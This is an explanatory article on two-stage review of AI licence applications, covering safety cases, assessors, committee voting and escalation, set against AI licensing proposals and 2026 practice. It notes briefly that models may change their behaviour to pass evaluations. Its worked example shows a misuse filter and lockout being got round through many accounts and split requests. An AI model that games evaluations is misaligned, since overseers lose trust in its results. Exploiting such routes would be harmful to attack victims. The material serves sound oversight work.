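# Two-stage review of AI licence applications: technical assessment, committee vote and escalation

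## What a licence review decides, and how the two stages work

Two-stage review is a procedure that a public authority could use to decide applications for a licence to train or release an artificial intelligence (AI) system. In the first stage, technical specialists working for the authority examine the developer's argument that the system is safe enough and write a report. In the second, a small specialist committee reads the report and votes. A unanimous vote grants or refuses the licence. If any member disagrees, the application goes to a higher board. Systems that the authority classes as lower risk can take a shorter route.

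No known AI authority uses the whole procedure, and no known bill or published proposal sets it out in full. It combines parts that exist separately, some in AI proposals and others in fields such as medicines and nuclear power. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI, includes several of these parts: a training licence, automatic approval for some applications, a safety board and a scientific advisory group. It does not include a committee vote, a unanimity rule or escalation from one body to another.

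Whether the design is good depends on what each stage contributes, what can be inferred from a unanimous vote given that all the voters have read the same report, and which flaws are missed on a shorter route because nobody looks for them.

### Licences, reporting duties and audits

A developer needs a licence from a public authority before it may train or release a covered AI system. A system is covered if the law applies to it, for instance because its training used more than a set amount of computation.

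A reporting duty leaves the decision to release with the developer. Some regulatory frameworks, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment, which is different from requiring them to get permission. In an audit, an outside examiner compares a company's practices or its system with a standard and writes up the findings. A bad audit may lead to a fine or an order, but unless the law also makes release conditional on passing, the developer can release the system while the audit is still under way. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require both independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

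Surveys of AI regulation sometimes group licensing with weaker requirements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a comparative assessment, counts approval, licensing and filing requirements under a single criterion, although a developer that only has to file a document may not need anyone's consent. A notification requirement can also develop into a licensing requirement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which companies first notify the government of large planned training runs, regulators later require a risk assessment, and regulators eventually approve particular runs in advance. Only the last step is licensing. Before then, a regulator who read an alarming assessment would need some other legal power to stop the run.

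*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers three points at which a licence could be required: training, the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who has them can run and modify), and access through an API, the interface by which customers send requests to a model on the developer's own computers. Before training, the developer can offer only predictions and plans because there is no system to test, whereas before release the authority's specialists can examine the model itself. Partly for that reason, the choice of when to require a licence is contested. A regime outlined by ARI, an American advocacy group, would not license training runs, only a company's use of the finished model.

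Licensing laws in other fields often add tests that have little to do with safety. A company that wants to launch rockets from Britain must give the regulator a safety case with its application, under rules reproduced in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Launch Operator Safety Case Licensing Statement* (2021). The regulator must also be satisfied about national security, international obligations and the applicant's financial resources, according to a UK government document on the same rules. An AI law could add similar tests. Two-stage review deals with the safety question, the one that calls for technical judgement.

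### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Energy, petrochemical and transport regulators turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that fixed design rules did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable general-purpose models. It divides a safety case into four parts and sketches an example for an imaginary model.

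The claim, or objective, is what the developer sets out to show. In the sketch, the claim is that the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The stated use, or scope, describes the system and the conditions in which the claim holds. In the sketch, the system is a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and open to anyone with a free online account, while a second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The scope also allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and supporting software, and for a certain amount of further training. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer must write a new safety case.

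The evidence in the sketch includes test results, a forecast of how far later improvements could raise the model's abilities, and a report from red-teamers (outside testers who try to make a system do harm). The argument connects this evidence to the claim. In the sketch, the argument is that the model could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried, because it would need certain capabilities to do so. Experts have drawn a red line for each of those capabilities, and the model scored below every line in the tests.

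The application needs the argument to connect its documents to the claim that the system is safe. No practical series of tests can directly measure a one-in-ten-million chance, so someone has to explain why the test results justify that number. A list of standards that the developer followed would not be enough either, because following them doesn't establish that the system is safe. Buhl and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case otherwise.

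A licence review decides whether the applicant's argument, given the evidence submitted, justifies the proposed use. This is a narrower question than whether the system is safe. Reviewers should therefore reject a harmless system if its safety case is badly argued, and they might approve a dangerous one because its safety case is persuasive.

Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch only as an illustration, and its central argument, that the model lacks the means to do damage, has become harder to make since 2024. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, traces recent US policy on AI to the announcement in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards will hold, or that the model will not use its abilities to do damage. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to give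 reliable assurance for systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They also report that critics in other industries say safety cases create false confidence, because a sound one is very hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly think that safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way. An authority that relies on safety cases to grant licences takes on that uncertainty, which is a reason to have more than one group review them.

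### The procedure, step by step

In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, a developer produces the safety case, a reviewer examines it and a decision-maker decides. A single regulator sometimes acts as both reviewer and decision-maker, but two-stage review separates these roles. The full sequence has seven steps.

1. Application. The developer works from the authority's published requirements. It writes a safety case for the system and its intended use, and submits it with the underlying test records.
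2. Completeness check. Administrative staff receive the file and compare it with the list of required documents. They send the developer either a confirmation or a request for whatever is missing. They form no view on the quality of the safety case.
3. Sorting by risk. A licensing officer receives the complete file and applies published criteria, such as how far the system's capabilities go beyond those of systems that already hold a licence. The officer produces a routing decision, which sends the application either to full review or to the expedited route, meaning a shorter review or automatic approval.
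4. Technical review. The authority's assessors receive the safety case, the test records and, if the system exists, access to it. They check whether the evidence bears out the argument, question the developer and write a report. They have no vote.
5. Committee vote. The members (take a committee of five) receive the assessors' report along with the safety case, and can put questions to the assessors. Each member votes to approve or to refuse. Together they produce a record of votes and reasons.
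6. Final decision or escalation. The committee's secretary receives the record and counts. Five votes to approve produce a licence, and five to refuse produce a refusal. After any other count the secretary sends the file to the board.
7. Board decision. The board receives everything the committee had, plus the members' votes and reasons. It produces a licence or a refusal, with reasons of its own. Since no body in the procedure stands above it, the board needs a voting rule that always yields an answer, such as a majority among an odd number of members.

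Under the unanimity rule, which applies at the sixth step, the committee's decision is final only if all five members vote the same way. A single member can therefore block a refusal as easily as an approval. Any split vote, whether four to one or three to two, goes to the board. Five yes-or-no votes can produce 32 patterns, 30 of them split, but the patterns are far from equally likely because the members have all read the same report.

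Much of this sequence is ordinary administrative practice. Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, handles safety cases in nearly the same order. In its *Safety Case Assessment Process Map* (2023), staff talk to the operator before submission, make administrative and then completeness checks, assess the safety case, possibly with an inspection, and complete a report. The Commission accepts or rejects that report, and a permit follows if it accepts. Sorting applications has precedents too. At the British Gambling Commission, caseworkers can grant many licences if they find no unresolved issues, while certain applications go to a regulatory panel.

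The Irish map also shows that the regulator allows itself two weeks to confirm that a file is complete and six months for the whole assessment, excluding any time spent on additional information. AI developers work to shorter schedules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a voluntary US government framework that gives officials access to a model for up to thirty days before release. A six-month review of every minor update could outlast the version under review, which is the practical reason for an expedited route.

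### Three applications

Three invented applications show how the steps work on different material. All three go to an authority with a five-member committee.

Application A is a small update to a model that already has a licence. The developer has trained the model on some newer text, using about 2% of the original computation. Its scores on tests for dangerous capabilities have barely changed, and its intended use is the same. The developer submits the old safety case with a short supplement. Staff find the file complete, and the licensing officer places it on the expedited route. One assessor confirms that the update stays within the original safety case's allowance for further training, and the authority extends the licence within days. The committee never sees the application. This saves the time of five specialists who would almost certainly have approved it, but if the new text taught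 the model something dangerous that the standard tests do not cover, only one person had a chance to notice.

Application B concerns a new model, more capable than any the authority has licensed. The developer argues that it cannot give an amateur meaningful help in making a biological weapon. In the main tests, the model stays below the experts' red line. But in a few red-team sessions, testers who gave it extra software tools got noticeably further. Some specialists regard those sessions as flukes, while others think the main tests failed to draw out what the model can do. The file is complete, and the licensing officer sends it to full review. The assessors report that the developer ran its tests properly and that both readings of the results are reasonable. Three committee members vote to approve and two to refuse, so the file goes to the board. The board has no new test results, only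 the five members' reasons for their votes, and must use these to decide whether to grant the licence.

Application C has a clearly inadequate safety case. Its developer wants to publish the weights of a new model and argues that filters will stop the model from helping criminals. All the test results come from a version running on the developer's own computers with the filters switched on. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters, so the results don't show whether the published model would be safe. The application passes the completeness check because every required document is in the file. The model is new, so the licensing officer sends the application to full review. The assessors explain this problem on the first page of their report, all five committee members vote to refuse, and the refusal is final without going to the board.

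The committee reached the right answer on C, but it is hard to say how much credit its five members deserve, because the assessors had already found the flaw and the members agreed with them. If the report had left out the mismatch and no member had spotted it in the safety case, all five might have voted to approve. The authority would then have licensed a system whose safety case has a serious flaw, which is a false approval, and under the unanimity rule the application would not have gone to the board.

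## Who assesses and who decides in AI licensing proposals and current practice

The closest known match to two-stage review among published AI licensing plans is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill from April 2024. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington research group, proposed a new federal agency that could issue permits in *Release* (2024). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Developers would need permits for "high-concern" systems, which either have at least one capability that could pose a major security risk or are at or very near the frontier of AI development. Hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment would each need a separate permit.

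Each application would go to a panel of three human "AI judges" picked at random. Private technical evaluators would help the panel, which would have 60 days to decide and could attach conditions or ask for revisions. A company that lost could appeal to a fixed board, which could look at the issues afresh, and then to the courts.

The bill has specialists who advise, a small panel that decides and a higher board. Mowshowitz's account doesn't give the panel's voting rule, which makes a large difference when judges are picked at random. Suppose the agency has fifteen judges, five of whom would refuse a certain borderline application, and discussion changes nobody's mind. Of the 455 possible panels of three, 345 (76%) have a majority for approval. Only 120 are unanimous for approval and 10 for refusal, so a unanimity rule would send the application to the board from the other 325 panels (71%).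 Under majority voting, a company that could resubmit once to a new panel after a refusal would win approval 94% of the time. Mowshowitz raises the problem of resubmissions and sees no easy answer.

Mowshowitz also thinks the bill's appeals favour the wrong side. Criminal courts give defendants repeated chances because their priority is to protect the innocent. A licensing agency should care most about never letting a dangerous model through by mistake, yet the bill gives the company several attempts. Mowshowitz would rather give companies a lower hurdle and one attempt at it. Jules Robins, another reader whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that the bill also gives a second official legal standing to challenge an agency head who is not cautious enough. Escalation after a split vote partly answers Mowshowitz's objection, since a doubtful approval goes to the board without anyone having to appeal.

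### Auditors, regulators and review boards

A year later the same group proposed a larger role for private examiners. The Center for AI Policy (2025) says its Responsible AI Act of 2025 would require independent auditors to certify that a system has adequate safeguards against catastrophe before its developer could get a deployment permit. A new federal office would review the audit and could require more safeguards before issuing the permit. Neither this announcement nor the group's web page for the bill, *Model Legislation* (2025), mentions a panel, a vote or an appeal. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, defended the plan as "a second pair of eyes" on the largest systems. But if the office's staff only read the audit, they will probably miss whatever the auditor missed.

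An older plan leaves both assessment and decision with one regulator. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for approving new types of aircraft. Before a large training run, the developer applies for authorisation with details of the model, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities will progress and proof of agreed security measures. During monitored training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans a set of experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer must pass those experiments before the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out the conditions of lawful use.

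The advantage of this order is that the regulator and the developer settle what counts as a pass before they see the results. In Application B, they would already have agreed how much weight to give the disputed red-team sessions, provided they had anticipated them. Salvador says one of the plan's main difficulties is writing requirements that are specific enough to test and complete enough to guarantee safety, and then designing reliable experiments for each. In the plan's summary, the regulator makes every decision, without a committee, a vote or an appeal.

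ControlAI's 2025 brief for Britain proposes turning the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, into a regulator that issues separate licences for training models, running large data centres and building applications on a licensed model. An AI Security Board would define the thresholds and capabilities that trigger a licence and could order a shutdown, but unlike the board in two-stage review, it is given no part in deciding ordinary applications. A scientific advisory group would supply expertise on capabilities and risks. The brief does not specify who inside the regulator would examine a safety case or sign the licence.

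ControlAI's American version is a little more specific about who would be in charge. A panel of commissioners would head the regulator, serving staggered terms after presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. ControlAI doesn't specify a voting rule, and because seats would be divided by party, choosing one would be a political decision as well as a technical one. On a five-seat commission, three members of one party could grant or refuse a licence by majority vote. A unanimity rule would require both parties to agree, but it would also let a single commissioner hold up any application.

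Of the proposals here, only *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Verma, Salha and other leadership fellows at Dartmouth College, gives case-by-case review to an expert board. It proposes a federal agency that would certify systems for deployment but would not regulate research and development. The President would nominate the members of the agency's Pre-Deployment Review Board, and both the Senate and the House would confirm them, for terms of two to four years. Members would come from fields including computer science, medicine, philosophy, civil rights and national security.

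That range would make unanimity hard to interpret. If a philosopher and a weapons specialist vote differently, they may disagree about whether the safety case holds up, or they may be asking different questions. The proposal has no voting rule. It includes a right of appeal for people affected by a system, such as rejected job applicants, but not for developers that fail to get a certificate.

It is also unclear which systems the board would review. In one passage it evaluates every system before certification, but under the detailed rules it reviews only those in the highest of three risk tiers, which covers uses such as medical diagnosis, predictive policing and autonomous weapons. Verma and colleagues put consumer chatbots in the lowest tier, where the main duty is transparency. The model in Application B is offered to the public as a chatbot, so it might never reach the experts who could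 judge whether it helps an amateur make a biological weapon.

### American practice in 2026

The US government has meanwhile begun to hold back models, although it has no licensing law. The voluntary framework for thirty-day previews comes from an executive order of June 2026. According to *New AI Executive Order*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, officials would use a classified benchmarking process to define which models the order covers, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

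On 12 June, less than two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to both. Access returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said it did so at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

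The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because no developer that watched what happened to Anthropic would feel free to refuse a request. OpenAI agreed to the limited release, so it is an inference that the company was pressured, though a reasonable one given the dates. Adam Conner wrote both this article and *The Many Open Questions*, so they are not two independent judgements. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also describes the administration as regularly preventing releases, on criteria that it has not specified.

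The White House completed the framework for these reviews by its deadline of 1 August, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Within days, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption described in its title. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in October Conner still listed which models it covers as an unresolved question. The public cannot tell which officials examined GPT-5.6, what they looked for, who cleared it or whether any of them disagreed.

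The main bipartisan proposal in Congress is a draft that relies on transparency and independent verification and does not require government approval before deployment, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The FRONTIER Act, which turns part of that draft into a bill, does provide for licences. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that these would go to the private organisations that do the verifying, under rules written by a Commerce Department under secretary.

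Illinois has already enacted a law requiring independent audits of AI developers. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor identifies any material departure from the law and recommends improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days, the developer must send the report to a state agency and the attorney general and publish a redacted version. The audit is not followed by a committee vote on whether the developer may go ahead.

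AI companies' own proposals differ on who could stop a release. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), Anthropic's framework in June would have let the government block or reverse a deployment, while the evaluator in OpenAI's could not block one. In a later Anthropic draft bill, which leaked in October, a judge would decide. The Next Web reported that under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

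Such a rule shifts the burden of proof from the developer to the government, which must show imminent catastrophe to get its order. That would probably decide the outcome for Application B, where the evidence has two reasonable readings. In two-stage review, the board could refuse the licence because the developer had not resolved the doubt, but a court could hardly find an imminent catastrophe based on a few disputed test sessions.

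### Britain's assessors without a decision

Britain has public assessors of AI models, but no body with the power to act on their findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, describes AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise but notes that it is not a regulator. Developers let AISI test their models voluntarily, which the MPs write does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action when AISI's assessment differs from the company's.

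The report identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Five correspond to parts of a licence review: Britain has no agreed risk thresholds, no legal powers of access to models, no independent checks on safety claims, no required safety evidence before release and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. Filling all five would bring Britain near to licensing, except that an understaffed authority with only the power to halt would miss dangerous models, while an understaffed licensing authority would delay harmless ones.

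The MPs also say that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept, and that scientists should inform those decisions. ControlAI's brief would have AISI grant the licences itself. Two-stage review falls somewhere between these positions, because it gives the vote to specialists who are neither the assessors nor ministers.

| Scheme | Who examines the evidence | Who decides | Voting rule | Appeal |
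|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 act | Private evaluators, for the panel | Three judges picked at random | Missing from Mowshowitz's account | Fixed board, then courts |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 act | Private auditors | A federal office | Missing | None given |
| Salvador, *Certified Safe* | The regulator | The regulator | Missing | None given |
| ControlAI, British brief | The regulator, with scientific advice | The regulator | Missing | None given |
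| ControlAI, American brief | The regulator, with scientific advice | The regulator, under party-balanced commissioners | Missing | None given |
| Verma and colleagues | Auditors, the agency and an expert board | The agency, after board review | Missing | None for developers |
| US practice, 2026 | Federal officials | The administration | Missing; procedure secret | None published |
| British practice, 2026 | AISI, if the developer agrees | The developer | No public decision to vote on | None |

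The column may be empty only because these plans were written to argue for creating a regulator, leaving its internal rules for later. Either way, evidence for the unanimity rule has to come from voting theory and from other fields.

### The case against licensing

Delay is the most practical objection. Under the 2024 model act, a developer would have to reapply after any substantial change to the model or its user base. Four consecutive reviews, one for each kind of permit, would take 240 days if each took the full 60. Mowshowitz adds that the act openly allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet its deadline, and he cites the US immigration system as a warning.

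Supporters reply that few applications would need the full procedure. Salvador argues that few models would need regulating because dangerous capabilities take such large investments to reach, and the 2025 act exempts any developer that spends less than $1 billion on training. Several plans also have a fast track for routine cases. American developers have had to wait even without a licensing law. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch. These short waits are a poor guide to how long a statutory review would take, because a few officials working in secret can move faster than an agency that has to hear the applicant and give reasons.

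Short deadlines also have drawbacks. Salvador notes that the American drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, the same period that the 2024 act would give its panels. Congress extended the agency's deadline to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

Critics also expect licensing to favour large companies. The 2024 act would score applicants partly on their resources, their reputation and how well they have forecast their systems' capabilities, all of which established developers can demonstrate more easily. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit, and warns that the agency could use the scoring to keep out newcomers. By Mowshowitz's count, developers who publish their models' weights would fail five of the eight deployment tests outright, because nobody can monitor or shut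 down a model that strangers run on their own machines. Mowshowitz, who supports strict rules for dangerous models, considers that the correct result. Under the act, reviewers would weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model.

The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. The 2024 act would excuse research and open-source projects from application fees, and the 2025 act's $1 billion spending threshold excludes nearly all but the largest companies. But spending is an imperfect guide to danger. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that low-cost models with open weights are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released, and an exemption based on cost lets these models through. To catch them while still protecting newcomers, an authority would have to sort applications by capability, which means testing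 at least some low-cost systems.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the objection to political discretion more than any other. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 act an unconstitutional system of prior restraint, the legal term for a government ban on speech before publication. His short statement gives no legal argument, and neither does Mowshowitz's reply that such critics object to every bill in the same terms. The Center for American Progress describes a more concrete danger. Without public rules, an administration could give one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.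 But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls.

The Center for American Progress argues that Congress should write the government's power to block a model into law. The executive could restrict a model temporarily, subject to compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a vote of Congress to overturn the restriction. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about the emergency powers in the 2024 act, which would let the President suspend permits and seize model weights for up to a year without Congress. He argues that a president would act anyway in a real emergency, so it is better to set out in law how. Events in the United States in 2026 partly support this, since the government stopped two models within a fortnight of the June order, which had disclaimed any licensing power.

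A statute would not remove discretion, however. Mowshowitz argues that a developer can satisfy a fixed list of technical requirements while defeating its purpose, but that reviewers allowed to look beyond the list may favour their friends. Two-stage review leaves room for such favouritism because its committee judges whether an argument is convincing. Much then depends on who appoints the members and for how long. The 2024 act would bar people from senior posts if they owned AI stocks or had worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years. Mowshowitz suspects this rule may be too harsh, and it would also exclude many of the people best able to read a safety case. ControlAI's staggered terms would make it harder for one president to replace a whole commission at once. The Dartmouth board has weaker protection because its terms last at most four years, so every seat would come up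 for renewal at least once during a single presidential term.

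## The technical review: what assessors check and what they report

In two-stage review, the committee bases its vote largely on a report by assessors, who have no vote themselves. The assessors choose what to test, and committee members learn most of what they know about the system from them. Buhl and colleagues describe what a reviewer of an AI safety case should examine. With a few additions, an authority could organise that work into six tasks: checking that the file is usable, questioning the developer, comparing each claim with its evidence, running independent tests, looking for hazards that the developer missed, and writing the report.

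An invented safety case shows what these tasks involve. A developer wants to offer a new model to anyone with a free account. The developer admits that the model can break into a poorly defended company network without safeguards, so the safety case depends on them. The safety case's objective is that a person with no hacking skills who spends a day seeking help with such an attack has less than a 5% chance of getting it. The developer claims that a filter blocks at least 99% of requests for this kind of help and that a monitoring system locks out any user after three blocked requests. Three attempts, each with at most a 1% chance of success, give the user at most about a 3% chance overall, which is within the 5% limit.

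### Completeness and questions

Once administrative staff have confirmed that the file contains every required document, the assessors check whether the documents give them enough information to assess the application. To judge a test result, they need to know which version of the model the developer tested, what prompts it used, how it scored the answers and what happened in every run, including any it discarded. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer also names the experts it consulted about the red lines, so a reviewer can ask them why they drew the lines where they did.

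The developer in the example has supplied logs from 200 test accounts, all of which the monitoring system locked after the third blocked request. The logs are in order, but they don't show how many accounts one person can open. The assessors ask, and the developer replies that it allows one account per email address.

The rules on deadlines affect how quickly a developer answers such questions. Ireland's energy regulator, CRU, doesn't count the time spent waiting for answers towards its own deadline, so a slow applicant delays only its own application. If that time counted, a developer could hold back an awkward answer until the assessors had no time left to follow it up.

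### Comparing claims with evidence

Buhl and colleagues ask reviewers to check whether the claims, if true, would establish the objective, and whether the evidence supports each claim. Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, with the objective at the top, the claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. A reviewer can then quickly see if a claim has no support.

In the example, the two claims would establish the objective if users have no way around the filter. The evidence for the first claim is good. The developer sent the filter 5,000 requests for help with an attack, and only 20 (0.4%) got through.

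The second claim fails because it concerns users, while the logs track accounts, and anyone can open more accounts by getting more email addresses. One assessor opens 40 accounts in an afternoon, enough for 120 attempts. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 120 attempts would give a 70% chance of at least one success. At the measured rate of 0.4%, the chance would still be 38%. These figures treat the attempts as independent, and a user who learned from each refusal might do better. At either rate, the developer has not met its 5% objective.

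The developer had assumed that each user has one account but had not written this down. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds a similar gap in published work on AI safety cases. One framework places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. When the argument is written down, reviewers have a specific statement to dispute.

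Good evidence usually gives a reason to believe a claim without proving it, and a later discovery can override that reason. Safety engineers call such a discovery a defeater. The extra email addresses are a defeater for the claim about locked-out users. Assessors can look for defeaters by assuming that all of the developer's evidence is accurate and asking how the claim could still be false.

### Independent tests

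Buhl and colleagues suggest that reviewers reproduce selected tests. The obvious ones to choose are those on which the objective most depends. In the example, the assessors write 1,000 new requests, because the developer may have adjusted the filter to suit its own requests. Four get through, the same rate as before. This gives 95% confidence that the true rate for requests of this kind is below 1%, so the first claim holds.

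Showing that a model lacks an ability takes far more testing than showing that it has one. A single successful break-in proves that the model can break in. If a model fails in all of 12 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who made ten attempts at that rate would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Assessors would need about 300 runs without a success to show, at the same confidence level, that the rate was below 1%.

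Assessors also can't assume that a model which struggles with easy tasks will fail at hard ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of OpenAI's models by the private testing company Irregular, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy hacking challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39% respectively. Neither solved any in the highest category, "Elite". The labels evidently reflect something other than difficulty for these models, so an assessor who tested only the easier levels could badly underestimate a model.

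Buhl and colleagues warn that models may change their behaviour to pass evaluations. If a model did this, assessors who repeated the developer's test would get the same wrong answer. They would then need evidence from the model's internal workings or its training, and the methods for obtaining that were still immature when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

### Hazards that the developer missed

Assessors will find it harder to think of other hazards just after reading the developer's list, so at least one should draw up a separate list before opening the safety case. In the example, that assessor notices that a user could split an attack into ordinary questions about running a network. The user would not ask for help with an attack in any single question, so the 99% figure would not apply. The team has no time to measure how well this tactic works and has to list it in the report as an untested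 hazard.

No such list will be complete, because nobody can go through every possible use of a general-purpose model. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) criticise recent work for assessing what a model can do without considering any particular setting. They argue for a safety case that covers the whole system, including the software around the model and the people who operate and use it. The failed claim in the example supports their argument, because the weakness was in the sign-up page and no test of the model alone would have found it.

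Feakins and colleagues also want reviewers to examine how a system was developed. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of careful decisions made throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the evidence. They argue that much of the work on AI safety cases concentrates on whether anyone can find a fault at the time of release. Assessors who took this criticism seriously would ask for training records that show, for example, whether the developer changed its methods to limit what the model learned about weapons.

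### Where fact ends and judgement begins

In principle, the assessors establish facts and the committee judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Application B, for the model that might help an amateur make a biological weapon, shows why this division is hard to maintain. The model passed the main tests, but suppose testers with extra software tools got noticeably further in three sessions out of forty. Anyone with the logs can confirm that count, but deciding whether the public should bear the remaining risk requires a value judgement.

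The committee actually disagrees about whether the main tests revealed everything the model can do. That question has a correct answer, but nobody can find it in the logs, so the assessors have to estimate how far a determined amateur with good tools would get. Their estimates depend on their experience and how cautious they are. Even saying that some testers got "further" involves judgement, because somebody had to decide which steps towards a weapon count as progress.

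A numerical limit in the law would not solve this. Suppose the law used the figure in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues and prohibited any system with a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in ten million or more. An assessor who estimated the chance at one in a million would in effect refuse the licence, and one who estimated it at one in a billion would in effect grant it, though both would appear to be reporting a fact. Other industries often set two limits. Activities above the upper limit are forbidden, those below the lower limit require nothing more of the operator, and those in between require every reasonable precaution. The committee would then have a real decision to make about systems between the limits, but the assessors' estimate would still determine which systems those were.

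OpenAI made similar judgements about its own models this year. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns* reported that, after internal tests, the company had flagged the model as possibly "critical", the top level in its own risk framework. OpenAI also suspended internal development work that lacked newly required security controls. It later rated a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as critical for cybersecurity and launched it with tighter safeguards, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Another decision-maker could have accepted the same rating and withheld the model.

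Assessors can't avoid making judgements, so they should make them easy to recognise. For Application B, they could first report the figure of three sessions in forty and describe what the testers did. They could then present each interpretation separately, with the reasons for it and the names of the assessors who hold it. A sentence such as "the model offers no meaningful help" mixes the results with the interpretation, and a committee member with a different standard for "meaningful" can't separate them.

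### What the report must carry forward

The committee needs to know the conditions of each test as well as the result. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that two models took over a simulated company network in every completed run of a hacking test, although the institute had not planted a way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and it stated that the results do not reflect how the models perform with the safeguards on.

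The institute also disclosed a setup error that, according to Thesis9, gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The models still had no login credentials. A committee told only that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 runs might conclude that it could break into such a network from outside, which the test did not establish.

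The report should explain whether each test condition is likely to have raised or lowered the result. The setup error made the attack easier, as did the absence of a security team watching the network. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, and the institute describes its results overall as "a floor, not a ceiling". For its next version, the institute plans to test an attacker outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold.

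Assessors also need to report their confidence more precisely than with a word like "high". For example, twelve successes in twelve independent runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that network, under those conditions, is above 78%. But because all twelve runs used the same network, they are much weaker evidence about other networks.

For the invented safety case, the main entries in the report might look like this.

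| | The filter blocks 99% of requests | Monitoring stops a user after three blocked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Holds | Fails |
| Test conditions | 1,000 new requests, all in English, each a single message | One assessor opened 40 accounts in an afternoon |
| Confidence | 95% that fewer than 1% get through, for requests of this kind | Near certain, since the assessor did it |
| Untested hazards | Attacks broken down into ordinary questions; other languages | Accounts bought in bulk |
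| Disagreement | One assessor of three thinks the requests were too easy to recognise | None |

The last row is the most likely to be lost in editing. A team that must agree on a single text tends to settle on wording nobody objects to, such as "the filter performed adequately", which would hide the third assessor's doubt. The report should give that assessor's reasons and, if possible, name a test that would settle the matter, so that the committee members can ask for it. If they don't learn of the doubt, all five may miss the same flaw.

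### Paper safety

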